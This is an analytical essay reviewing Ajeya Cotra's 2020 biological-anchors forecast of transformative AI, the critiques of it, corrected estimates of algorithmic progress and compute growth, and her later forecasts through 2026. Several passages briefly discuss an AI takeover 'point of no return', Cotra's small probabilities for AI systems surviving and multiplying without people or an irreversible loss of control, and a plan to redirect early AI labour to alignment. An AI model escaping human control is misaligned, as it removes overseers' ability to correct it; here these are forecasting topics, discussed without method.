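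By February 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only two breaks in the trends: a change in the growth of training runs around 2010, and a faster rise in METR's time horizons from about 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. It treats neither as the kind of insight Yudkowsky had expected. He was right that the date was too late, but so far the reason has been deep learning itself. TAI could still require a new method.

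### Always 30 years away

Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that any forecast puts strong AI 30 years in the future. Cotra's model gave a date of 2052, which was 32 years away at the time. He predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate "showing that AGI is 30 years away".

Past forecasts fit the rule loosely. In 1988 Moravec gave a date 22 years away, as did Ray Kurzweil in 2001. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge chose a date exactly 30 years away, but he knew the rule and may have been joking. Karnofsky objected that people who saw the pattern in a chart of old forecasts were mentally removing the outliers. Matthew Barnett, who had drawn the 30-year line on that chart, then ran a regression and found a typical gap of about 25 years between a forecast and the date it predicted.

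Moravec's forecast may also be a poor example of failure. Christiano pointed out that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano interpreted the forecast as a range between those dates. Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's book and found that it predicted a personal computer would match the brain in 40 years, which would be 2028, and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50.

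Later versions of Cotra's forecast have not fit the rule. Her 2022 median was 18 years away, and Davidson's was 20 years away when he published it in 2023. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave 2030, so the predicted wait has shrunk by much more than the number of years that passed.

### Trends under the anchors

The blogger nostalgebraist accepted more of Cotra's reasoning than Yudkowsky did but thought the anchors contributed little. He argued that the elaborate model's results came mostly from assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, even the computation needed to rerun evolution becomes affordable.

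The hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor supports him. If chips stopped getting cheaper in 2025 while budgets and algorithms followed Cotra's assumptions, the curves would cross around 2220 instead of 2044. If algorithms never improved but chips kept getting cheaper, the crossing would move only to about 2066.

Scott Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first, and that the model was still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. This is fair, but a meteor strike is very unlikely in any given decade, while many engineers doubted that chip prices could keep falling at the old rate until the 2040s.

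A reader of Cotra's August post made a similar objection about regulation, which her model also left out. Governments had tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and in 2020 had confined much of the world's population at home. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so governments could control them too. The reader wrote that if regulation delayed TAI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no such delay would look bad in hindsight for leaving out one of the most important factors.

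By 2026 Alexander thought nostalgebraist had been wrong about Moore's law, since advanced AI seemed likely to arrive before the law broke down. But he thought nostalgebraist had been "spiritually correct" about the model, because a forecast with dozens of inputs could depend on one or two rough guesses. Algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an aside as a second weak input, turned out to matter more than his main example. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, had objected that Cotra used single values for such trends instead of ranges.

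### Twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework and argued about how much computation would be enough for transformative AI. He imagined that researchers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times as much computation as the largest training runs of the time, and asked what they could build. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, so these researchers would have about 10³⁵. He sketched several systems, including OmegaStar and Skunkworks, and challenged doubters to explain why none of them would be transformative.

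He thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough and reported that Cotra put the chance at 50%. Her figure matches the weights she gave her anchors. The three anchors with the lowest requirements have a combined weight of 35%, and about half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% lies below 10³⁵.

This one probability nearly determines her median. In the hand calculation, a training run that needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods becomes affordable around 2048. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that this would be enough, and kept the rest of Cotra's assumptions, would put the chance of affordable TAI by 2048 at 80% and their median well before that. The thought experiment therefore lets people who disagree about dates discuss instead what could be built with a given amount of computation, without having to forecast chip prices.

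The weakness of imagining a system like OmegaStar is that the sketch can leave out whatever obstacle would have stopped the real project, such as a lack of suitable data. Cotra was trying to account for one such obstacle when she argued for long horizons.

Kokotajlo also thought that people shouldn't put much weight on the assumption of a brain-sized network, though he considered it a reasonable anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the choice of anchors mattered less than the critics supposed. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel each other out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Kokotajlo's argument has more effect because it removes probability only from the high end.

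Nobody had tested his claim by 2026. At the pace that Crox calculated, effective compute will reach 10³⁵ FLOP around the start of 2032.

### Alexander's verdict

In February 2022 Alexander reviewed the exchange for Astral Codex Ten. To illustrate the case against biological anchors, he invented a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and forecasts space travel for the year when ships become as large as the Moon. Alexander adjusted the numbers a little and got 2052. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate ship size, which is easy to measure, when space travel depends on inventing the rocket.

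Cotra answered this criticism in her draft by arguing that knowledge and computation can substitute for each other, since someone with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution until it produced one. Better ideas then mean that the same result takes less computation, which her model already includes as algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objected that a truly new idea would not fit on a smooth trend.

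Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He gave the anchors different weights, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth and slowed the fall in chip prices, but made algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes cancelled others, so the small total shift is weak evidence that the model is robust.

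Alexander thought Yudkowsky's most persuasive arguments were his doubts about biology and about smooth progress, but that they mostly made the forecast more uncertain. In Cotra's favour, Christiano had compared natural designs with human ones and found that the natural ones were usually better by a few orders of magnitude at most, which a forecaster can include as a margin of error. Shulman's view that new methods follow computation also supported Cotra, and Alexander found it plausible.

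Alexander concluded that the report should change his views by an amount that was not "literally zero". Cotra's date was close to what he already believed because it fell between the Metaculus forecast, in the 2040s, and a survey of AI experts, in the 2060s. Yudkowsky had deliberately given no probability distribution, though he had accepted, not entirely seriously, a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030. Alexander compared Yudkowsky's position to "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it" and saw little he would do differently if he accepted it.

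That last judgment now looks less sound for anyone who allocates money or staff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that work to prevent an AI takeover probably does the most good if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years, and that work to improve the future after that danger has passed does the most good if automation takes longer.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Open Philanthropy in December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that its mistaken timelines had controlled funding and crowded out better views. Someone with inside knowledge agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a reasonable summary of the organisation's position around 2020, but said it left out a great deal. Another participant replied that Cotra would deserve credit for resisting prominent forecasts such as *AI 2027*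 if they proved much too early, which they still might.

### Whose arguments she accepted

Of the people Cotra thanked in August 2022, Shulman had contributed to the most points, including three of her four most important reasons for the revision. He and Christiano had contributed to the lower bar for transformative AI, he and Davidson to the point about investment feedback, and he and Kokotajlo had helped her picture what short-horizon training could look like. Shulman had also defended her emphasis on hardware against Yudkowsky.

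All of these changes keep the 2020 framework's method and alter only its inputs. Even the GPT-N hypothesis is another anchor, with its size based on the brain.

She did not accept Yudkowsky's claim that biology was irrelevant. A reader of her post argued more mildly that the anchors should be only a loose starting point, which observed progress in machine learning could easily outweigh. Her sixth reason, surprising benchmark results, was a small step toward that view. She conceded more on nostalgebraist's point, saying that her trend lines needed more thought, but her draft had already raised the problem, so his criticism may not have prompted the concession.

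Another reader found everyone's arguments inconclusive and noticed that Cotra, Metaculus users and Yudkowsky's colleagues reached similar medians for very different reasons. The reader thought the debate was mainly useful for exposing disagreements about other things. Cotra largely agreed but also wanted outsiders to hear that "it really could be soon".

### What she still rejected

Cotra's post also listed claims common among people with short timelines that she still didn't believe. One was that AI would suddenly become much more general after researchers stumbled on a "deep core of intelligence". She instead expected coding models to take over AI research gradually. She also thought that TAI would probably combine deep learning with existing techniques, such as search (which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used) or looking up stored text, rather than rely on deep learning alone. Progress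 up to 2026 looks more like what she expected, although gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a later jump.

She also doubted that a small or cheap project would build TAI. She gave about a 15% chance that training it would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that the company that built it would be worth less than 2% as much as the biggest technology companies. Both chances had risen because an earlier date leaves less time for budgets to grow. In her 2020 projection, the largest training budget passes $10 billion in 2031, and her 2022 probabilities imply roughly a 20% chance of TAI by then. The 15% figure is consistent with these numbers if she expected spending to grow a little faster than she had projected.

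Cotra thought it much more likely that a small laboratory would grow into a very large company before it built TAI. Anthropic has so far followed that path. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, TAI will very likely come from the United States. The cost is still uncertain, since a rich company could need less than $10 billion for the decisive training run.

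The remaining claim was that a "point of no return" could come well before TAI. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines this as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer significantly reduce it, and argues that it could come years before the economy starts to grow explosively. Kokotajlo told another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay that he cared about this date and didn't really care about TAI.

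Cotra was not sure exactly what "point of no return" meant. She noted that if alignment is hard enough, one could say the point passed 20 years ago, when nobody started work on it. She thought changing course would get steadily harder, but that some drastic options, such as shutting down all the data centres, would remain until very late. When a reader suggested that the first hugely popular AI product would mark the point, she disagreed because people could still do a lot afterwards, including alignment research.

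Her main strategic conclusion in 2022 depended on this. She had begun to consider whether limited AI systems could do a great deal of alignment research in the months or year before AI systems could take over the world. She still held a version of this idea in her 2026 interview with Wiblin, when she discussed using early transformative AI to solve the problems it creates. Under this plan, when AI starts to automate AI research, companies would move much of the AI labour from building better AI to protective work. Until then, people should concentrate on preparations that take a long time. The plan requires companies to divert that labour just when it would speed up their own progress the most.

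## Which assumption did most to make the forecast too late?

Cotra's 2022 post changed many inputs but left almost unchanged the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. Her 2020 report assumed that this requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, while most later estimates put the halving time at six to nine months. Measurements have contradicted this assumption more clearly than any other, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in her date to it. That diagnosis is largely right, but it leaves out a limit Cotra placed on the total gain from algorithms.

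### How she chose the rate

Cotra wrote in the draft that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. They derived their 16-month halving time from six models, training each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. They also reported that the running time of commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months on fixed hardware between 1996 and 2017.

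Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's 2013 paper on six fields. It mostly predated the deep learning boom, and Cotra didn't examine it in detail. Christiano, who knew the results, thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened these times. She also assumed that progress would be slowest, and its total most limited, for the anchors that required the least computation. For the short-horizon anchor, she assumed the requirement would halve every three years and fall at most a hundredfold, compared with every two years and at most a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to shorten the times instead.

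There was already some evidence for shorter doubling times in algorithmic efficiency. A reader pointed out under the August 2022 post that Hernandez and Brown had found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems than for image classifiers. Another reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested a doubling time of about one year, and asked Cotra whether she still assumed 2.5 years. The post doesn't revise the measured rate. It mentions faster algorithmic progress only as a possible result of more investment or help from AI.

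### What later estimates found

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a halving time of nine months for image classifiers. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that look very similar. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated about threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

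The three estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI estimated the training computation needed to reach a set level of performance, while Amodei was guessing. Gundlach and colleagues started from the prices that users pay to run models, then tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Developers can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, by training a smaller one for longer, so the figure from Gundlach and colleagues could differ from Epoch AI's even if both were exact.

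Epoch AI describes software progress as a shift in the line that relates training computation to capability. A single yearly figure works only if the line shifts equally everywhere, which it doesn't. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale. The gain can also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's overall capability index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

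Alexander says the 2020 estimate was low because AlexNet's performance had become an easy target. Researchers had already found most of the savings available there, while large savings remained at the frontier. He writes that the apparent speed of progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had expected the opposite bias, that narrow benchmarks would make progress look too fast.

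The threefold figure is disputed as both too low and too high. One analysis grouped models by benchmark score and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 16- to 26-fold a year in some groups. Those rates probably overstate algorithmic progress, because developers increasingly train models with benchmarks in mind and some test questions leak into the training data. On the other side, some critics think Epoch AI's method confuses reaching existing performance with less compute with making larger models better. Crox allowed for this in his update of Davidson's model by including a cautious scenario in which algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year.

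The effects of better algorithms and more computation are also hard to separate in historical data. If the companies with the best algorithms also train the largest models, a statistical analysis may attribute some of the algorithms' gains to model size and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If the best algorithms come from developers with little computation, the estimate will be too high. Threefold a year is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true rate could be quite different.

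### The forecasts against the data

Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. The table below adds Cotra's assumed growth rates from 2025 onwards, using the medium-horizon anchor for algorithms. The figures are yearly multiples, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson's online model | Epoch AI's data, as used by Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
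| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical computation | 1.9 | About 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.4 | About 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.6 | 2.5 | About 12 |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a somewhat smaller gap, between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth in effective compute. Its table splits the 10.7 into 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and threefold growth in efficiency. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence. It also includes the length of training runs, which both forecasters had ignored.

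Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the forecasts seems to apply to the years before 2025, when Cotra expected budgets to catch up quickly. She forecast that the cost of the largest training run would rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year. Multiplying that by her growth in FLOP per dollar and Alexander's figure of 30% a year for her algorithmic progress gives about 3.8. If his figure does cover those years, that would also explain why he calls her "pretty close" on spending, although her rate after 2025 is far below the one Crox used.

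Her projection for physical computation in 2025 was good. It implied that the largest training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, above 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of about $400 million. She had overestimated the budget and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, so the two errors partly cancelled.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo's thought experiment concerned a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, from the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 to 10³⁵. At a constant growth rate, the time needed to cross it is:

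**years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year takes 21.6 years to reach 10³⁵ FLOP, which puts the date around the beginning of 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year takes 11.7 years, so it reaches the same level ten years earlier.

In the same formula, correcting only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, raises the forecast growth to about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the wait to 13 years. Correcting only physical computation raises growth to about 4.7-fold and cuts the wait to 18 years. By this measure, algorithmic progress was the larger error, accounting for about three-quarters of the gap between the original and fully corrected growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

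A faster rate also makes the other disagreements less important. Underestimating the computation that TAI needs by a factor of ten makes the forecast 1.8 years too early at the slower rate and one year at the faster one.

The calculation assumes that the fast growth lasts until 2032, which is doubtful. Crox expected physical computation to keep growing at that pace only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again on serving its users. He therefore slowed the growth of both computation and algorithms in his central scenario.

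### The limit on total gains

In the hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress leaves the forecast at 2044, because better algorithms can reduce the compute requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. They reach that limit in 2040 at Cotra's rate and in the spring of 2026 at threefold a year. Either way, the requirement then stays at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which nobody can afford until 2044.

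| Yearly gain from algorithms | Halving time | Crossing with the thousandfold limit | Crossing without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra) | 24 months | 2044 | 2042 |
| 1.5-fold (Crox's cautious scenario) | 21 months | 2044 | 2041 |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 2044 | 2039 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 7.6 months | 2044 | 2032 |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 6 months | 2044 | 2031 |

The result is similar for the short-horizon anchor, which has a hundredfold limit. Threefold progress moves its date from 2036 to 2034 with the limit and to 2028 without it.

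*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* states that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if the correction removes the forecast's thousandfold limit on total efficiency gains as well as raising the rate of progress. The limit now looks too low. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, algorithms have already reached it, yet METR found in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic that progress was speeding up. Some limit must exist, but nobody knows where it is.

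The table also shows that more of the error came from the evidence Cotra had than from her judgment. Without the limit, Hernandez and Brown's rate would have given 2039, three years earlier than her own rate, which assumed a longer halving time. The other seven years, from 2039 to 2032, come from the difference between the image classifiers in their study, the best available, and the later language models.

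### What Crox's rerun changed

Crox brought Davidson's model to 2030 partly by using measured growth rates, which were not enough on their own. The larger effect came from reducing the computation needed to automate the whole economy from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000.

| Change to Davidson's online model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
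| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

After making both changes, Crox allowed growth to slow and gave an average date of 2030, with a range of 2026 to 2035. The growth rates therefore account for five or six years of the shift when applied alone, and the lower requirement for about eight.

He derived the lower requirement from what AI could already do. He guessed that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that training them had taken roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six more orders of magnitude. Starting from 2.5%, it takes a little over five, which puts the requirement at 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

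METR's tests of research engineering and interviews with researchers gave some support to the guess of 2.5%, but Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. The six orders of magnitude are also an estimate, made by Davidson. This part of the rerun is much less certain than the growth rates, which people can check against spending, chip prices and finished models.

Kokotajlo had long argued that the computation requirement mattered most. In a discussion of Hadshar's analysis, he wrote that changing only Cotra's distribution for the requirement, to one he found reasonable, gave a median of around 2030. If he is right, the requirement did at least as much as algorithmic progress to make the forecast late. Nobody can settle that until someone builds TAI, or trains a model with the computation he thinks would be enough and finds that it falls short. The assumption about algorithmic progress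 is therefore the largest error anyone can demonstrate so far, though it may not be the largest in the model.

### Fixed values hid the uncertainty

Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, saw part of the problem early. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he changed Cotra's model to reflect his objections to its inputs and got earlier dates. He wrote that he had not selected only the objections that led to earlier dates. In December 2023 he added that even his aggressive forecast now looked too slow and that his median was 2030 or earlier.

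He had two more years of data than Cotra, and he predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices, which left out her uncertainty about both.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had used a distribution that gave equal probability to yearly gains of 1.4-fold, 1.7-fold and threefold, with no limit on the total. The hand calculation would then put the medium-horizon anchor's date at 2042, 2039 or 2032, with a one-in-three chance of each. The average date would be only about four years earlier than 2042, but a date in the early 2030s would be much more likely.

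Cotra had discussed which inputs mattered most and published a version of the model that readers could adjust. Alexander thinks a formal test of every input might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The test would have had to vary both the rate of that progress and its limit, since varying the rate alone would have made the medium-horizon date look insensitive to it.

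### Would a better rate have changed her date?

A reader of Alexander's essay questioned whether one bad parameter had caused the late date. The reader suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little choice of rate, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only suitable study, and that most of her other inputs had turned out to be about right. The reader answered that her 2022 post had moved the date by ten years without directly correcting algorithmic progress, so she could have changed other inputs.

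The model was flexible. Kokotajlo changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Someone objected that a person who can get either 2030 or 2050 from a model is really relying on intuition. Kokotajlo agreed that his intuitions still played a central role, but said that working with the model had changed them.

But some adjustments would have been hard to defend. With threefold progress a year and no limit on the total gain, keeping the medium-horizon anchor at 2044 would take a starting requirement of about 6 × 10⁴² FLOP, which is higher than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. Keeping the limit, which she had chosen largely by judgment, would have been the easy way to keep the date. Nothing in the draft shows that she chose it for that reason, and a forecaster who had seen threefold annual gains would have had good reason to reconsider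 a limit that would be reached within seven years.

### Has 2050 been refuted?

The assumed growth rates were too low, but nobody can yet say whether the 2050 median was too late, because TAI has not arrived. One participant in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* made this point about timelines in general. Matthew Barnett went further in the same discussion in December 2025, arguing that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for TAI as Cotra had defined it. He gave his own median as around 2045.

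His argument depends on the demanding definition, which requires growth of 20–30% a year. Barnett noted that most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. Many of those who now expect "AGI" by 2030 mean a system that can do most cognitive work. Such a system could exist for years before the economy grew ten times as fast, if factories, energy or physical labour limited growth.

The definition is based on what the software would do if people used it everywhere it was profitable, so slow adoption by cautious companies wouldn't justify a later date. Barnett's position therefore depends on obstacles that would remain even if everyone who could profit from the software were using it.

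His dates are also hard to get from Cotra's model with corrected growth rates. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would pass 10⁴¹ FLOP, her median for the evolution anchor, by about 2038. Someone who accepts that rate and still expects TAI in the mid-2040s must think that growth will slow sharply, that all six anchors are too low, or that something other than computation will limit TAI. All three are possible, and the rising cost of data centres makes a sharp slowdown quite likely.

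## What has she forecast since 2022?

Cotra has made several forecasts since August 2022, but few are about transformative AI. Her successive medians (2040, then 2036, then 2031 or 2032) are each for a different event, so they should not be read as a single trend.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast | Compared with TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | TAI | 50% by 2040 | The same |
| November 2023 | AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by about 2036 | At least as hard |
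| 2024 | AI that can do everything people can do | Below 50% by 2030 | Harder |
| Early 2025 | AI that adds as much to AI research as ten times the labour | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 | Easier |
| 2025, published February 2026 | AI that beats the top human experts at all remote work | "Probably in the early 2030s" | Harder |
| January 2026 | The same | 5% by the end of 2026 | Harder |
| January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research at the leading company | 10% by the end of 2026 | Enough for TAI, on her 2022 view |
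| March 2026 | The same | Still about 10% by the end of 2026 | Enough for TAI, on her 2022 view |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year if the recent acceleration compounds (an extrapolation, not a probability) | Much harder |

The 2036 date comes from *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue in which Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each gave a median for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They discussed how well skills transfer between tasks, how reliable models would become, and whether clumsy systems that sped up AI research could quickly lead to more general ones.

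Her expectations probably shifted between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 she thought TAI required less than the ability to do nearly all remote work. If she still thought so in 2023, her median of 2036 for that ability implies a median for TAI of 2036 or earlier, at least four years before the date she had published.

### Faster agents, missing assistants

In early 2025 Cotra told Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that her timelines were now roughly similar to his, perhaps a year later at the 25% mark and a year or two later at the median. Another reader calculated that this meant a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. These forecasts were for AI that helps AI research as much as having ten times the labour would, which Cotra said she found a bit hard to picture.

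That reader then compared her forecast with the 2020 model, which gave a 5.2% chance by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032, and concluded that her probabilities had risen about fivefold. But the two forecasts are for different milestones. Under the Cobb–Douglas rule that Cotra later used, ten times the labour makes research only about three times as fast, which is less than the manyfold acceleration she had in mind in 2022. Someone else in the discussion thought their own median would be about two years later for TAI. Adding two years to Cotra's median would put her median for TAI at 2033 or 2034, six or seven years earlier than in 2022.

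Her main reason was that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She told 80,000 Hours that in late 2023 she had invited proposals for difficult, realistic tests of agents, because most tests were still multiple-choice. The tests Open Philanthropy funded contained tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected models to need two to three years to reach top scores, and to be about halfway there by the end of 2024. Instead, they seemed likely to reach top scores in early 2025, after a year or a year and a half.

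One reader doubted that agents could do several hours' worth of programming. On Cybench, a hacking test that Cotra had funded, every model in a recent evaluation had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes, though the evaluation left out OpenAI's new o3. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so a typical professional might need hours for the same tasks. Claims about "hour-long tasks" therefore depend on the skill of the people being timed, and so do METR's measurements.

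Other evidence made her more cautious. She had expected a product that could book flights, reserve restaurant tables and do simple shopping before agents could do hour-long programming tasks. No such product had arrived, and AI agents were still useless to her personally. The lack of such assistants had already disappointed her in 2022. She told Kokotajlo that if they had arrived alongside the fast benchmark progress, her timelines would have matched his, which still had a median of 2027.

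At a DealBook panel in 2024, the moderator asked whether AI that can do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Cotra did not raise her hand, but seven or eight of the ten or so panellists did. Most of them then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the apparent contradiction, they switched to much weaker definitions of "AGI". Other people's medians, like hers, therefore need to be read with their definitions in mind.

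### The early 2030s

80,000 Hours published its interview with Cotra in February 2026 but seems to have recorded it in 2025, since Wiblin, the host, still introduced her as a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. When he asked what she thought most likely, she said that "top-human-expert-dominating AI" would probably arrive in the early 2030s. The term is Greenblatt's and means a system that beats the best human experts in every field, such as virology or software engineering, at work that can be done remotely.

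She thought such systems could take control of robots and factories within perhaps a year or two, and use them to make more of the chips they run on. She also saw a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

This is better evidence of shorter timelines than her 2025 figure for tenfold labour. Beating the top experts at everything is harder than doing 99% of remote jobs, yet her date for it was a few years earlier than the one she gave in 2023 for remote jobs. The size of the shift is uncertain because the most likely year comes before the median in a forecast with a long tail of late dates, so her median for this milestone could have been in the mid-2030s.

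Cotra also told Wiblin that, in judging whether an acceleration had started, she would put most weight on observed productivity inside AI companies. If they were making discoveries faster than before, that would be "a very late but also very clear signal". Benchmark scores would not be enough, she said, because models reach the top of each test long before the test can show that they are dangerous.

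By early March 2026 she had moved to METR, where she works on risk assessment, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Her former employer had by then renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Her colleagues at METR include the people who measure time horizons, one of the quantities she had just forecast.

### How she did on 2025

On 13 December 2024, Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey by the forecasting group Sage. In January 2026 she reviewed the results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her predictions had been too high for almost every benchmark and far too low for revenue.

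FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was the exception among the benchmarks. The best score on its first three tiers rose from about 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a week after she made her prediction.

The revenue question was about the combined December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, multiplied by 12. Cotra predicted that this figure would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Sage's starting figure may explain part of the miss, since a friend of Cotra's put the true 2024 level at about $6.4 billion. Applying Cotra's growth rate to that gives $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

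She noted that she had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated practical use, the opposite of the errors that conventional wisdom says people make. She had also expected the public to care more about AI than it did. Cognitive Revolution reports that she still came third among more than 400 participants.

### The predictions for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published medians for the end of the year. The Epoch Capabilities Index covered 37 benchmarks at the time.

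| Measure | Level in January | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About a work week (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | None stated | 166 (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | On track for over $200 billion without xAI (July) |

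All three medians mostly continued existing trends or assumed that growth would slow. The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which would take it from 154 to almost exactly her median of 169. She called her revenue median of $110 billion a roughly fivefold increase, like the one she thought had happened in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and fivefold growth would have given about $150 billion.

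Cotra also named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. She was about 80% confident in each prediction. She expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party but not a wedding for 100 guests, and to play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old but not to match top players at a complex new game. In mathematics, she expected AI to be able to solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but not to write a paper from scratch that a top journal would publish.

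Cotra gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance. She would count research as automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. In January she thought that firing them would basically halt progress. She gave a 5% chance to AI that beats the top experts, mainly through a scenario in which AI research became automated in mid-2026 and progress then accelerated sharply. She gave a 2.5% chance to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and a 0.5% chance to an irreversible loss of control over AI. But she thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026.

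### Why the software forecast was too low

Her time-horizon forecast looked wrong within two months. METR calculates an AI's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. In January, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was just under 5 hours, or 5 hours 20 minutes after METR enlarged its set of tasks. METR then put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours.

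On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. She didn't rely on the 12-hour figure, which METR had corrected from 14.5 hours after an error in its model and which had a 95% confidence range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The enlarged task set had only 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 at least once, and four of them in all six attempts.

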